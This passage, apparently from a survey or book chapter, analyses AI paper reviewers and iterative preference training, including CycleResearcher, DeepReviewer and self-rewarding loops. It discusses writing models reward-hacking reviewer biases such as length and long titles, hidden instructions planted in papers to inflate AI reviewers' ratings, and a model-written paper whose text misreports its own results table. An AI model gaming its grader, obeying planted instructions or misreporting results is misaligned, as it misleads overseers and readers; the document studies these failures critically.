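A model can do well on proxy error without telling good papers from bad. Suppose it gives every paper the average rating. Its squared error is then $v$, the variance of true quality between papers, plus the stand-in's noise. A human reviewer's squared error is $\sigma^2$, the variance of individual scores around a paper's true quality, plus the same noise. The constant guess has the lower error when $v$ is smaller than $\sigma^2$, meaning that quality varies less between papers than scores vary for the same paper. The correlation between two reviewers of one paper is $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, so this happens whenever that correlation is below 0.5.

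*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.18 across 112,180 pairs of human reviews from ICLR 2026. For ICLR 2024, the source of Review-5k, *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of the average human rating within research areas, which ranged from 0.60 for AI ethics to 0.73 for generative models. With four reviews per paper, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.27 to 0.40 between two individual reviewers.

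Beating a single human on proxy error is therefore easy. Based on those correlations and the human error above, guessing the same score for every paper would give a squared error of about 1.4 to 1.8. CycleReviewer's 1.43 could be anywhere from no better than that to about a fifth lower.

Weng and colleagues address the objection that CycleReviewer might be playing safe with middling scores by comparing its score distributions with those of human reviewers. The lowest score it gives a paper tends to be around 3, 5 or 6, as with human reviewers, and the highest tends to be around 6 or 8. Its average scores mostly run from 4 to 7. This rules out the possibility that the model is giving every paper the same score, but it doesn't show that the right papers get the high scores, because shuffling the scores among the papers would leave every distribution unchanged.

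The decision accuracy is better evidence. CycleReviewer's decisions were right 74.24% of the time, while giving every paper the same verdict would be right about half the time on this test set. The squared error is also useful evidence if the distributions match. When two sets of scores have the same mean and the same variance $V$, the squared error between them is $2V(1-r)$, where $r$ is their correlation. CycleReviewer's squared error against the mean of all the human reviewers was 1.25. On the same rough assumptions as before, $V$ is between 1.1 and 1.6, so $r$ is between about 0.4 and 0.6. CycleReviewer can therefore tell stronger papers from weaker ones, but with a good deal of error.

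### Scores and rankings

For training, a reviewer's ranking of drafts matters more than the error in its scores. A reviewer that scored every draft two points too high would have a large proxy error but still produce the same preference pairs as an accurate one.

Qin and colleagues found that changing the prompt can bring an AI reviewer's ratings much closer to human ratings while barely improving how it ranks papers. They tested ten reviewing prompts with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. Adding guidelines and an instruction to be selective, which included choosing the lower rating when undecided, cut the absolute error from 1.577 to 0.942. The rank correlation with the average human rating, which measures agreement on order alone, rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. A further instruction to take about a point off each preliminary rating brought the model's average almost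 level with the human one but gave the lowest rank correlation of all, 0.321. The prompt with the highest rank correlation, 0.423, had an error of 1.464. Similarly, in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a stricter prompt brought one Gemini model from 2.9 points above the human average to 1.7 above, but its rank correlation barely changed. The general models of 2024 may therefore have ranked papers better than one would expect from their errors.

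Qin and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a language model from 2019, to predict the average human rating from a paper's text. On papers it had not trained on, it reached an absolute error of 0.790 and a rank correlation of 0.607, better on both measures than DeepSeek-V3.2 with any prompt tested. CycleReviewer's comparable error was 0.87, on a different sample of the same year's papers. SciBERT is tiny by current standards and writes no review, so a model can evidently predict much of the human average without reading the paper as an expert would.

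Current general models rank papers about as well as a human reviewer does, and perhaps better. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference had made its decisions, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Each model estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. Claude Opus 5.5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the mean score of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human on the same papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had correlations of 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for a third human. The uncertainty intervals around all three differences narrowly include zero.

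The ratings themselves were much less useful, because the twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 on ICLR's new four-point scale in 473 of 475 reviews. In a training loop, that would leave many drafts tied. Prompts can also narrow the range of scores. AgentReview, a system that simulates a review panel, scores nearly everything between 4 and 6, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) attributes the lack of high scores to an instruction to give a 7 only to exceptional papers.

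Ratings also change when a provider updates its model. The share of papers rated favourably fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn submissions, although the two versions' percentiles correlated at 0.73 on another sample. A developer who switched to a newer version between rounds could not compare scores from before and after. Switching to a different model would also change which drafts win. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models' average ratings of the same 150 papers ranged from 3.95 to 8.43, and the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

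These rankings compare unrelated papers on different topics, but the loop has to rank drafts that one model wrote from the same prompt, which probably differ much less in quality. Suppose the reviewer's errors are independent and normally distributed, with the variance of 0.65 estimated above. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is plausible for conference submissions, the reviewer would put two papers in the right order about 77% of the time. If the standard deviation among drafts is only 0.3, the figure falls to 61%. The true figure could be higher, because any error that the drafts share, such as a bias for or against their topic, cancels when the reviewer compares them.

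### Reviewers trained by reinforcement learning

CycleReviewer learned by copying human reviews token by token. A survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, describes newer systems trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for qualities of the finished review. The 2026 designs reward quite different things.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to investigate a paper step by step. At each step, the model chooses which section, table or equation to read next and updates a log of claims, open questions and notes. Every strength and weakness in the final review has to cite entries in the log. The model first imitates a much larger one and then trains with GRPO. Part of its reward comes from another model's ratings of the review's technical depth and grounding in the paper, and part from how close its score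 $\hat{s}$ is to the human average $\bar{s}$:

$$r_{\text{score}}=1-\frac{|\hat{s}-\bar{s}|}{9}$$

On 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026, ProReviewer averaged 0.88 on this measure. Fang and colleagues also retrained CycleReviewer on their own data, using the same 8-billion-parameter base model, and it averaged 0.84. Dividing by nine makes both models look more accurate than they are, because these scores correspond to average errors of about 1.1 and 1.4 points on a ten-point scale.

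A second test shows that such agreement can depend very little on checking a paper's reasoning. Fang and colleagues planted one logical error in each of 115 papers and counted how often a review listed it among the weaknesses. ProReviewer caught 27% of the errors and the retrained CycleReviewer caught 2%. The original CycleReviewer, with 123 billion parameters, might do better. But training with a reviewer that misses nearly all such errors would do little to teach a writing model to avoid them.

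The quality of a review's text is also a poor guide to the accuracy of its score. Fang and colleagues prompted a 397-billion-parameter model to follow ProReviewer's procedure, without training it to do so. The model wrote the best-rated reviews in their comparison, but its score agreement was 0.72, compared with 0.78 to 0.83 for other prompting methods on the same model.

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) left numerical scores out of their training data. Conferences usually publish final ratings, which reviewers may have changed after the authors replied, so the ratings may not match the text of the first review. The same problem could affect any AI reviewer trained on final ratings. InternReviewer, a 30-billion-parameter model, can search an index of about 593,000 computer-science papers. It is rewarded for writing reviews similar in meaning to human ones,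 following a set format, making a reasonable number of searches and citing only papers that its searches returned.

Training InternReviewer nearly eliminated invented references, but it had less effect on how often people preferred its reviews. Annotators chose its reviews over human-written ones in 85% of comparisons, up from 80% before training. They chose GPT-5.2's reviews in 90%. All the published percentages are multiples of five, which suggests a small number of comparisons. Because InternReviewer gives no score, a training loop would need a way to turn its reviews into a ranking.

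*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) rewards an 8-billion-parameter model for covering nine aspects of a review, including criticism, praise and suggestions. It also rewards reviews that agree with a description of the manuscript's figures and with a separate assessment of its novelty. On 234 manuscripts from computer science, biology and physics, the model had the highest total score for coverage, which it was trained to increase. Criticism was the only aspect that declined during training. All nine aspects count equally, so the model could lose some criticism and still raise its total by improving on other aspects. The novelty reward didn't clearly work either. The full version scored 0.56 for agreement with the novelty assessment, while a version trained without the figure and novelty rewards scored 0.58. Training a reviewer on a reward can evidently produce behaviour its developers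 didn't want, as it can with a writing model.

*ReviewGuard* (2026) describes an AI reviewer trained to predict citations. Across 2,365 papers, two versions of it reached rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.64 with the papers' citation standing within their field and year. Training on citations avoids the noise in human ratings, but a model can predict citations partly from a paper's topic or signs of prestige, and a writing model could imitate these without doing better research.

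According to Wu and colleagues, AI reviewers now imitate the tone of human reviews fluently but remain weak at judging novelty. They add that scoring AI reviewers by their overlap with human reviews can penalise valid points that are worded differently, and that scoring them with AI judges tends to favour longer answers and certain styles.

### From human papers to optimised drafts

The papers in these tests were written by people, mostly for human reviewers. In a training loop, the AI reviewer scores a language model's drafts instead, and in the earlier three-draft example the correlation between score and quality turned negative as the mix of drafts changed. CycleReviewer's error of 0.92 was measured on submissions from the same conference and year as its training data. CycleResearcher's drafts differ from those submissions both because a model wrote them and because their experimental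 results are invented.

Qin and colleagues found a bias that a writing model might exploit. Compared with human reviewers, all four general models they tested were more generous to papers with long titles than to papers with short ones, by 0.74 to 0.91 points after adjustment for other features. Among human-written papers, title lengths vary for many reasons and the bias distorts only some comparisons. But if long titles themselves raise the score, a writing model could learn to lengthen every title, raising its scores without improving the papers.

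Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their writing model might learn superficial patterns that CycleReviewer scores too highly, and they propose updating the two models together in future work. Testing whether CycleReviewer still agrees with human reviewers as the writing model trains would require new human reviews of drafts from each round to recompute the proxy error.

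## The CycleResearcher experiment: training on simulated peer review

Weng and colleagues used CycleReviewer's scores to train CycleResearcher, a model that turns a list of references into a complete machine-learning paper. They built it in three sizes, but used only the smallest, with 12 billion parameters, to test the parts of the method separately.

### Learning to write papers

The fine-tuning data, Research-14k, come from papers accepted between 2022 and 2024 at major conferences on machine learning, language processing and computer vision. The dataset has 12,696 training examples and 802 test examples, and the test papers are more recent than the training papers. The reported counts don't quite match, since Weng and colleagues report collecting source files for 7,725 papers, while their conference slides describe about 14,000.

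Each example pairs a paper with its reference list and the abstracts of the cited works. Another language model extracted an outline from each paper, and Weng and colleagues placed each part of the outline before the text it describes, so that CycleResearcher would learn to plan a section before writing it. The model starts with the motivation and main idea, then writes the title, abstract, introduction and method, so it writes the abstract before it has any results to summarise. Next it outlines the experiments and their results, writes those sections, and finishes with the conclusion.

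Outlines and text together average 28,000 tokens per paper. Training examples for the 12B model were limited to 32,000 tokens, and a randomly chosen part was removed from longer ones. The model trained for 12,000 steps with 16 examples per step, or about fifteen passes over the data.

### The preference rounds

As prompts for the next stage, Weng and colleagues used only the reference lists of 4,152 recent machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv. A reference list reveals a good deal about its paper, so some of the credit for a draft's idea may belong to the researchers who chose the references. All drafts for a prompt share this advantage, so it shouldn't affect which one wins.

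CycleResearcher wrote its three drafts per prompt at a temperature of 0.4, and CycleReviewer's mean scores determined the preference pair. This temperature is lower than the 0.8 to 1.3 that Pang and colleagues used, and it keeps the drafts similar, so the reviewer's errors have more influence on which draft is preferred. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate, that the drafts' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the reviewer's errors have a variance of 0.65. The highest- and lowest-scoring of three drafts would then differ by about 1.5 points in score but less than 0.2 in true quality, and in about a third of the pairs the preferred draft would be the worse one. The model can still learn from such pairs, because the errors partly average out over many of them, unless the reviewer keeps making the same error.

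Each round used a random third of the data, about 1,384 prompts, to reduce overfitting. The model made one pass over the resulting pairs, using SimPO with an added NLL term. The learning rate was one-eightieth of the rate used in fine-tuning. No draft is revised during this procedure, although Weng and colleagues call it a cycle of research, review and revision.

CycleResearcher doesn't report the number of training rounds or the values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. "Iterative" could therefore mean two rounds or ten, which makes it hard to compare the experiment with the mathematical predictions about repeated rounds.

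To save memory, the preference stage cut the 12B model's texts to 18,000 tokens, removing the end. If the drafts were about as long as the fine-tuning examples, more than a third of a typical draft was missing from the loss, including much of its results and conclusion. CycleReviewer still scored the complete paper, so when a draft lost a comparison because of a weak results section, training made its introduction and method less likely and may not have penalised the results section.

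### What a reviewer can reward when the results are invented

CycleResearcher ran no experiments during training. Weng and colleagues required it to fabricate its results, because running real experiments for thousands of drafts would have greatly slowed training. They call the results "entirely fictional" on their project page. They intended the model to develop ideas and plan experiments for people or other systems to carry out.

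A reviewer can still judge whether such a paper's question is interesting, its method makes sense, its planned experiments would test that method, and its writing is clear. It can also check that the numbers agree with one another and with the conclusions. But neither the reviewer nor a human expert could tell from the text whether the method works.

CycleReviewer learned to score from papers that mostly reported experiments their authors had run. Strong results in those papers are evidence of a good method, so it is reasonable to give them credit. CycleResearcher, however, can make up its results. A draft with a modest, believable improvement and tidy comparisons may score higher than one that reports a failure, even though neither experiment took place. Cutting off the ends of drafts probably weakened the incentive to invent impressive results tables, but the abstract and introduction also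 include results, and the model trained on those sections.

CycleReviewer's ratings suggest that inventing results does little to lower a paper's score. On a four-point scale for soundness, it gave the 12B model's papers an average of 2.71 and human-written preprints 2.70. It gave 2.48 to ten papers from AI Scientist, an earlier system that prompts commercial models to carry out experiments and write them up. Those ten papers differ from CycleResearcher's in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the reviewer favours invented results. But it rated invented experiments as highly as real ones, so its soundness rating is a poor guide to whether the evidence is sound.

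Weng and colleagues also published a paper based on real experiments. The 12B model planned the experiments and wrote up the results, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the code. The paper is about how neural networks come to generalise beyond their training data, and its text misreports the results. The text says that weight decay, a technique for limiting overfitting, raised accuracy on new data and widened the gap between training and validation performance, but the table shows accuracy falling from 1.5% to 0.5% and the gap narrowing. The text also says that larger models have higher peaks in this gap, but the table gives 4.699 for the large model and 4.736 for the small one. This is only one paper, but it illustrates a limit of preference training on invented results. Such training does little to teach a model to report inconvenient numbers accurately, because a model that makes up its results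 never has to report any.

### The 12B ablation

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to see how much each contributes. In theirs, Weng and colleagues compared four versions of the 12B model, using CycleReviewer to score the papers and decide which to accept. The last two rows give its judgements of human-written papers, and those in the final row had all already been accepted.

| Papers | Mean score | Accepted by CycleReviewer |
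|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.36 | 35.14% |
| Without preference training | 5.12 | 29.80% |
| Without iteration | 5.21 | 32.91% |
| Without the NLL term | 4.91 | 12.03% |
| Human-written preprints | 5.24 | 29.63% |
| Human-written conference papers | 5.69 | not applicable |

Most of the model's performance comes from fine-tuning. Before any preference training, CycleReviewer already accepted the model's papers about as often as human preprints. Preference training raised CycleReviewer's scores by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale, about half the difference between the preprints and the conference papers. Selecting the best of 100 drafts from the trained model added 1.66 points to these scores.

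The version without iteration presumably had one round of preference training. If so, the first round raised the mean score by 0.09 and the later rounds added 0.15, whereas the acceptance rate rose more in the first round (3.11 percentage points) than in the later rounds combined (2.23). These figures don't show whether the scores were still rising, had levelled off or had begun to fall by the last round.

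The extra 0.15 may come from more data and training rather than from iteration itself. If each round used a third of the prompts, a model trained for several rounds also saw more pairs and took more training steps. Pang and colleagues separated these effects in their maths experiment, but the CycleResearcher ablation did not.

#### How large is the uncertainty?

The table gives no error bars and no results from repeated training runs. If each version had written one paper for each of the 802 test examples, and the papers were independent, the standard error of a difference in acceptance rates would be about 2.4 percentage points. The 2.23-point gain from iteration would then be less than one standard error, and the 5.34-point gain from preference training as a whole would be a little over two. With fewer papers, both effects would be harder to distinguish from chance. The 23-point drop without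 the NLL term would be clear even with 200 papers per version.

Another reason for caution is that Weng and colleagues elsewhere in the same paper give the full model's acceptance rate as 31.07%, again with a mean score of 5.36. The average lowest and highest scores differ slightly between the two reports, so the reports may cover separate batches of papers. If so, acceptance changed by four points between batches from the same model, nearly twice the apparent effect of iteration. If 31.07% is the better estimate, the full method's acceptance rate was lower than that of the version without iteration and only 1.3 points higher than that of fine-tuning alone. The mean score is probably more reliable than the acceptance rate, since it uses more information than a yes-or-no verdict and was the same in both reports.

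#### Why the NLL term matters so much

Without the NLL term, the model produced repetitive text and serious errors. Its mean score from the reviewer fell to 4.91, below the 5.12 it had before training on that reviewer's preferences.

This looks like outcome B in the earlier worked example, where both drafts become less likely. It isn't reviewer gaming, which would have raised the scores. The small learning rate, one of the safeguards that Meng and colleagues credited for SimPO's stability, wasn't enough to prevent it here.

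Most of the training signal may even have come from the NLL term, since the printed formula, as noted earlier, gives it far more weight in a long paper. With 18,000 tokens, $\beta=2.5$ and $\lambda=1$, a small change in the chosen draft's probability affects the NLL term at least 7,200 times as much as the SimPO loss. Unless the code averaged the NLL term over tokens or used a tiny $\lambda$, the rounds amounted to fine-tuning on the drafts that CycleReviewer scored highest, and the rejected drafts had little effect.

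Two more versions would have helped to settle this. One would train only on the chosen drafts, to show whether comparing them with rejected drafts adds anything. The other would train on drafts picked at random, to show whether the reviewer's choices matter. Fine-tuning a model on its own low-temperature drafts makes it more confident in what it already tends to write, and that alone might raise its scores.

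### Grading with the training reviewer

CycleReviewer selected the training pairs and also produced every score in the ablation. The 0.24-point gain therefore shows that training moved the papers towards what CycleReviewer scores highly. The gain could come from better papers or from papers that CycleReviewer mistakenly overrates.

Weng and colleagues looked for this kind of exploitation by training a second reviewer on the Review-5k test papers, which the first reviewer had not trained on. The second reviewer gave the full model's papers a mean score of 5.29, compared with 5.36 from CycleReviewer, and accepted 28.65% of them instead of 31.07%. Their text gives the difference in mean score as 0.14, but the table shows 0.07, and 0.14 matches the difference in the average lowest scores. They conclude that the model learned genuine research skills rather than just exploiting one reviewer, but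 add that the small drop deserves further study.

The test can detect whether the writing model exploits quirks specific to CycleReviewer, and it found little such exploitation. But both reviewers are versions of Mistral-Large-2 fine-tuned on reviews from the same conference and year, so they probably share many biases. If both overrate confident claims or familiar formats, their scores will agree however much the writing model exploits this.

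The second reviewer also scored only papers from the finished model. It would need to score papers from the version without preference training to show how much of the 0.24-point gain carries over to its scores. A score of 5.05 for those papers would mean the whole gain carries over, and 5.29 would mean none of it does.

### The proposed remedy and the team's later work

Weng and colleagues say the writing model could game the reviewer because the two models don't update together. They suggest synchronising the updates, using several reviewers at once, or training a reviewer on examples designed to fool it.

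Synchronised updates would help only if the reviewer had new training data. CycleReviewer was trained on human reviews of human-written papers, and retraining it on the same reviews would not help it detect the faults in CycleResearcher's latest drafts. Training it on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes. The new data would have to come from people reviewing some of the generated papers, or from another source of evidence such as real experiments. Anthropic's weekly retraining, described earlier, used fresh human feedback.

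Weng and colleagues acknowledge other limits of a fixed reviewer. CycleReviewer's knowledge ends in January 2024, so it struggles to judge whether newer work is original. It also reads only text, so it cannot inspect figures. Weng and colleagues still say that repeated rounds let CycleResearcher adapt to evolving publication standards. That claim is hard to reconcile with a reviewer trained once on a single year's reviews.

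The team didn't apply the remedy to its next reviewer. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepReviewer-14B by supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, without training a writing model alongside it. The dataset covered 13,378 papers from two years of ICLR and included examples of reasoning used to check a paper's novelty and find evidence behind each criticism. On ICLR 2024 papers, DeepReviewer's squared error was 1.31, compared with 2.49 for a 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) used DeepReviewer to grade AI-written papers because it agreed more closely with human reviewers.

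The improvement is less impressive for choosing between drafts. DeepReviewer put 62.4% of pairs of ICLR 2024 papers in the right order, compared with 61.6% for CycleReviewer. On ICLR 2025 papers the figures were 64.0% and 59.3%, but DeepReviewer had trained on other papers from that year and CycleReviewer had not. Zhu and colleagues also hid instructions in papers to test whether the reviewers could be manipulated. These raised DeepReviewer's average rating by 0.31 points, compared with 4.26 for one Gemini model. The test doesn't measure the subtler threat of a writing model gradually learning what a reviewer rates highly.

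DeepReviewer gave CycleResearcher's papers much lower scores than CycleReviewer did. In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used DeepReviewer to grade 28 papers from five AI systems. The six papers by the 12B CycleResearcher averaged 3.75 out of ten, and DeepReviewer accepted none of them. It found experimental weaknesses in all 28 papers. Six is a small sample, and the team cautions that publicly available papers may not be typical. If developers tend to publish their better papers, typical ones would score even lower. The result casts doubt on CycleReviewer's average of 5.36, but it doesn't show that preference training caused the difference, because DeepReviewer didn't grade papers the model wrote before that training.

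The team later built *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which relies on real experiments and uses commercial models without preference training. An AI reviewer scores ideas for their usefulness, quality and value for exploration, and the system uses the scores to choose which to test. A coding agent runs the experiments, and only an idea that beats the existing method becomes a paper. The system generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100. Only 21 led to advances, so about 98% of the ideas that passed the AI reviewer's screening failed when tested. Many failures were to be expected, because the team had chosen problems where the existing methods were already strong. CycleResearcher's training did not test ideas with real experiments.

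## Experiments that measure quality after each round

Weng and colleagues published no round-by-round scores for CycleResearcher, but several other teams have published them for their own training loops. Those teams trained chat assistants, whose answers are far shorter than a paper, and most of them tested on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a judge, usually a version of GPT-4, compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The standard error is at most 1.4 percentage points for a win rate of 20% and 1.8 for one of 50%, so a change of a point or two between rounds may be due to chance.

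### A model that grades itself

Yuan and colleagues published one of the earliest series in January 2024. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them to form the pairs for DPO. Its win rate rose from 9.94% after fine-tuning to 15.38% after the first round of DPO and 20.44% after the second. Yuan and colleagues call these three models iterations 1, 2 and 3, though only the last two had preference training. The two gains are almost equal, although the second round used 75% more pairs.

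Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each. They preferred the final model to an ordinary fine-tuned one on 66% of the prompts and the ordinary one on 18%. For the model after one round, the figures were 56% and 20%. The test was small and the judges had a stake in the result, but their preferences agree in direction with GPT-4's judgements.

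The model also became slightly better at judging answers. Given two answers that people had ranked, it agreed with their order 78.7% of the time before preference training, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. The grading examples used in fine-tuning made a larger difference, since a model fine-tuned without them agreed 65.1% of the time.

Over the two rounds, scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, rose from 3.83 to 4.17 for maths, code and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 for writing, humanities and similar categories. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths word problems fell from 60.3% to 59.3% and then 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. They also point out that their prompts contained little reasoning.

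### Longer answers in every round

Over the same two rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. These win rates were not corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, so part of the improvement may come from length alone. Repeated rounds make the problem worse. If the reviewer favours length, the chosen drafts are longer than the rejected ones, training makes the next drafts longer, and the reviewer again picks the longest.

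Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, saw how far this can go with a fixed reviewer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using a 34-billion-parameter reward model called Starling to label the pairs. Without any control on length, the answers averaged 5,600 characters by the third round, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. Some of the text was meaningless repetition. The win rate was 57.6% before correction for length and 45.5% after it. (The text of the paper puts the corrected figure at 12%, which seems to be the gap between the two.)

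Their remedy adds the difference in length to the DPO loss. In the earlier notation, with the previous round's model as the reference,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,G(y_w)-\beta\,G(y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$, set to 0.02, is the strength of the penalty. At the start of a round both gains are zero. If the chosen draft is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the expression inside $\sigma$ is already 2, and training pushes the pair apart with only 12% of the maximum force. If the chosen draft is 100 tokens shorter, the expression is −2 and the force is 88% of the maximum. The model therefore learns about seven times as much from a pair whose better draft is also the shorter one.

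With this penalty in the last two of three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.7% to 29.4%, 42.1% and then 50.5%, while the answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. The first round used existing answers from a public dataset, so again only two rounds trained the model on its own drafts.

The same models scored lower on two other tests after three rounds than after one. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, a single round of DPO gave a win rate of 22.1%. Three rounds gave 20.7% with the length penalty and 18.1% without it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. AlpacaEval 2 showed large gains in every round, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have missed both declines.

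Researchers can also control length earlier, when they turn the reviewer's scores into pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) subtracted a small amount from each draft's score for every character. Before this correction, chosen drafts were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. They looked for a penalty that would bring this difference close to zero, and found one that left chosen drafts 21 characters shorter on average.

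After one round with this penalty, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a length-controlled win rate of 18.9%, compared with 13.3% without it. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. Too strong a penalty evidently makes a model leave things out. For papers, which have a conventional length, it may be safer to balance the pairs than to reward brevity.

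### When the gains stop

Chen and colleagues also ran one of the clearest tests of a third round. They started with two models that had already been through DPO on preference data from a public dataset, and tried two ways of letting each model score its own drafts. In one, the model wrote a grade out of five, much as in Yuan and colleagues' loop. In the other, which the team calls DICE, a draft's score was the reward implied by the model's latest training,

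$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}$$

so the highest scores went to the drafts that had gained most in probability during the previous round. DICE also included the length correction and mixed some of the original preference data into each round.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that graded itself rose from 18.20% to 20.30% after one round and 21.80% after two, then fell to 16.86% after the third, below its starting point. DICE did better in every round but also fell sharply in the third.

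More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the self-grading loop for four rounds with another 8-billion-parameter Llama and found continued gains. The table compares these series with Liu and colleagues' penalised loop. Wang and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o, so only the changes between rounds, not the win rates themselves, can be compared with the others.

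| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fixed reviewer | 17.7 | 29.4 | 42.1 | 50.5 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama grading itself | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama with DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr grading itself | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 | – |
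| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr with DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama grading itself | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |

All four of Chen and colleagues' series peaked in the first or second round. The third-round drops for Llama and for Zephyr with DICE are too large to be explained by which prompts were sampled, although repeating the training might give a different result. Fu and Xue saw a similar fall in plain iterative DPO, from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three.

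DICE has a limit that follows from its formula. If training reached the exact DPO solution, each round would multiply the draft's probability by the same ratio as the round before:

$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\propto\frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}$$

Apart from the length correction and the mixed-in data, every round would repeat the change that the initial preference training made. The loop would then behave as if its reviewer were fixed, so the compounding result would apply. Amplifying that change can help at first if the initial training was too cautious, but the model learns nothing new about quality in later rounds.

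Chen and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts in every round was another cause. Wang and colleagues used new prompts each time and kept gaining for four rounds. That fits the explanation, but the two experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the effect of the prompts alone. New drafts also matter. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for a second round on the original preference data, without new drafts, its win rate fell from 13.4% to 5.0%.

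Wang and colleagues attribute the fading gains to the chosen and rejected drafts becoming more alike, because the model's worst drafts improve as the model does. Over four rounds, the quality gap between the two, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. DPO pushes the probability of the chosen draft up and that of the rejected draft down, and these pushes nearly cancel when the drafts are nearly the same. Wang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about smoothness, the distance between the model's internal representations of the two drafts limits the size of the update.

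This explains why a loop slows down, but not why quality falls, because an update that shrinks to nothing cannot make a model worse. Reviewer errors are a likely cause of a fall, since they have more influence when the drafts are alike, as CycleResearcher's low-temperature drafts probably were.

To keep a gap in score between chosen and rejected drafts, Wang and colleagues took rejected drafts from the original model whenever these scored lower than the current model's worst. This change alone raised the win rate after four rounds from 19.9% to 25.7%. They then added a temporary model, trained one step ahead, to supply better chosen drafts. Two rounds of the full method reached 27.9% and took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. Its answers were also longer, at 2,063 characters compared with 1,882.

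Replacing the model's own grades with those of a separate 6-billion-parameter judge worked about as well as self-grading, and a 13-billion-parameter judge did clearly better. Self-review is convenient, but it may give worse results whenever a stronger reviewer is available. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 53.0% to 55.0%, so the loop didn't damage the model's mathematical ability, in this experiment at least.

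Liu and colleagues' loop was still improving when they stopped it, and they provide a useful check on whether further rounds could help. After round three, best-of-n selection with the same reward model raised the length-controlled win rate from 50.5% to 58.7% with eight answers per prompt, and to 61.6% with 64. The reward model could therefore still pick out drafts that the GPT-4 judge preferred. If best-of-n selection had stopped helping, another round of training on the same scores would have been unlikely to help. The check needs no training, so a developer could run it before every round.

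### Training the judge as well as the writer

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model's judging improved only as a side effect. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained this skill directly in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and gave it some training in grading. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer eleven times. The average grades determined which answers were paired for DPO.

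For each prompt, the judging data used the answer whose eleven grades varied most. The same model then acted as a "meta-judge", reading two of the written judgements of that answer, together with the marking scheme, and deciding which was more accurate. It compared every pair of judgements in both orders, because models often favour the text that comes first. These comparisons gave each judgement a rating, like a chess player's, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgements became a preference pair.

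Suppose one judgement gives an answer 5 out of 5 for being complete, and another gives it 3 because it ignores half of the question. If the answer does ignore half of the question, a competent meta-judge picks the second judgement, and training makes the model more likely to judge that way. No person checks the meta-judge, so training can also pass its mistakes on to the model.

#### Choosing the shortest good draft

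Wu and colleagues controlled length through the choice of drafts. Any draft that scores close enough to the best one counts as top-tier, and the loop chooses the shortest draft in that tier. On the other side, it rejects the longest draft in a matching bottom tier. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the top tier starts at

$$S_{\max}-\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$$

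where $\rho$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The table shows five drafts, with $\rho=0.25$.

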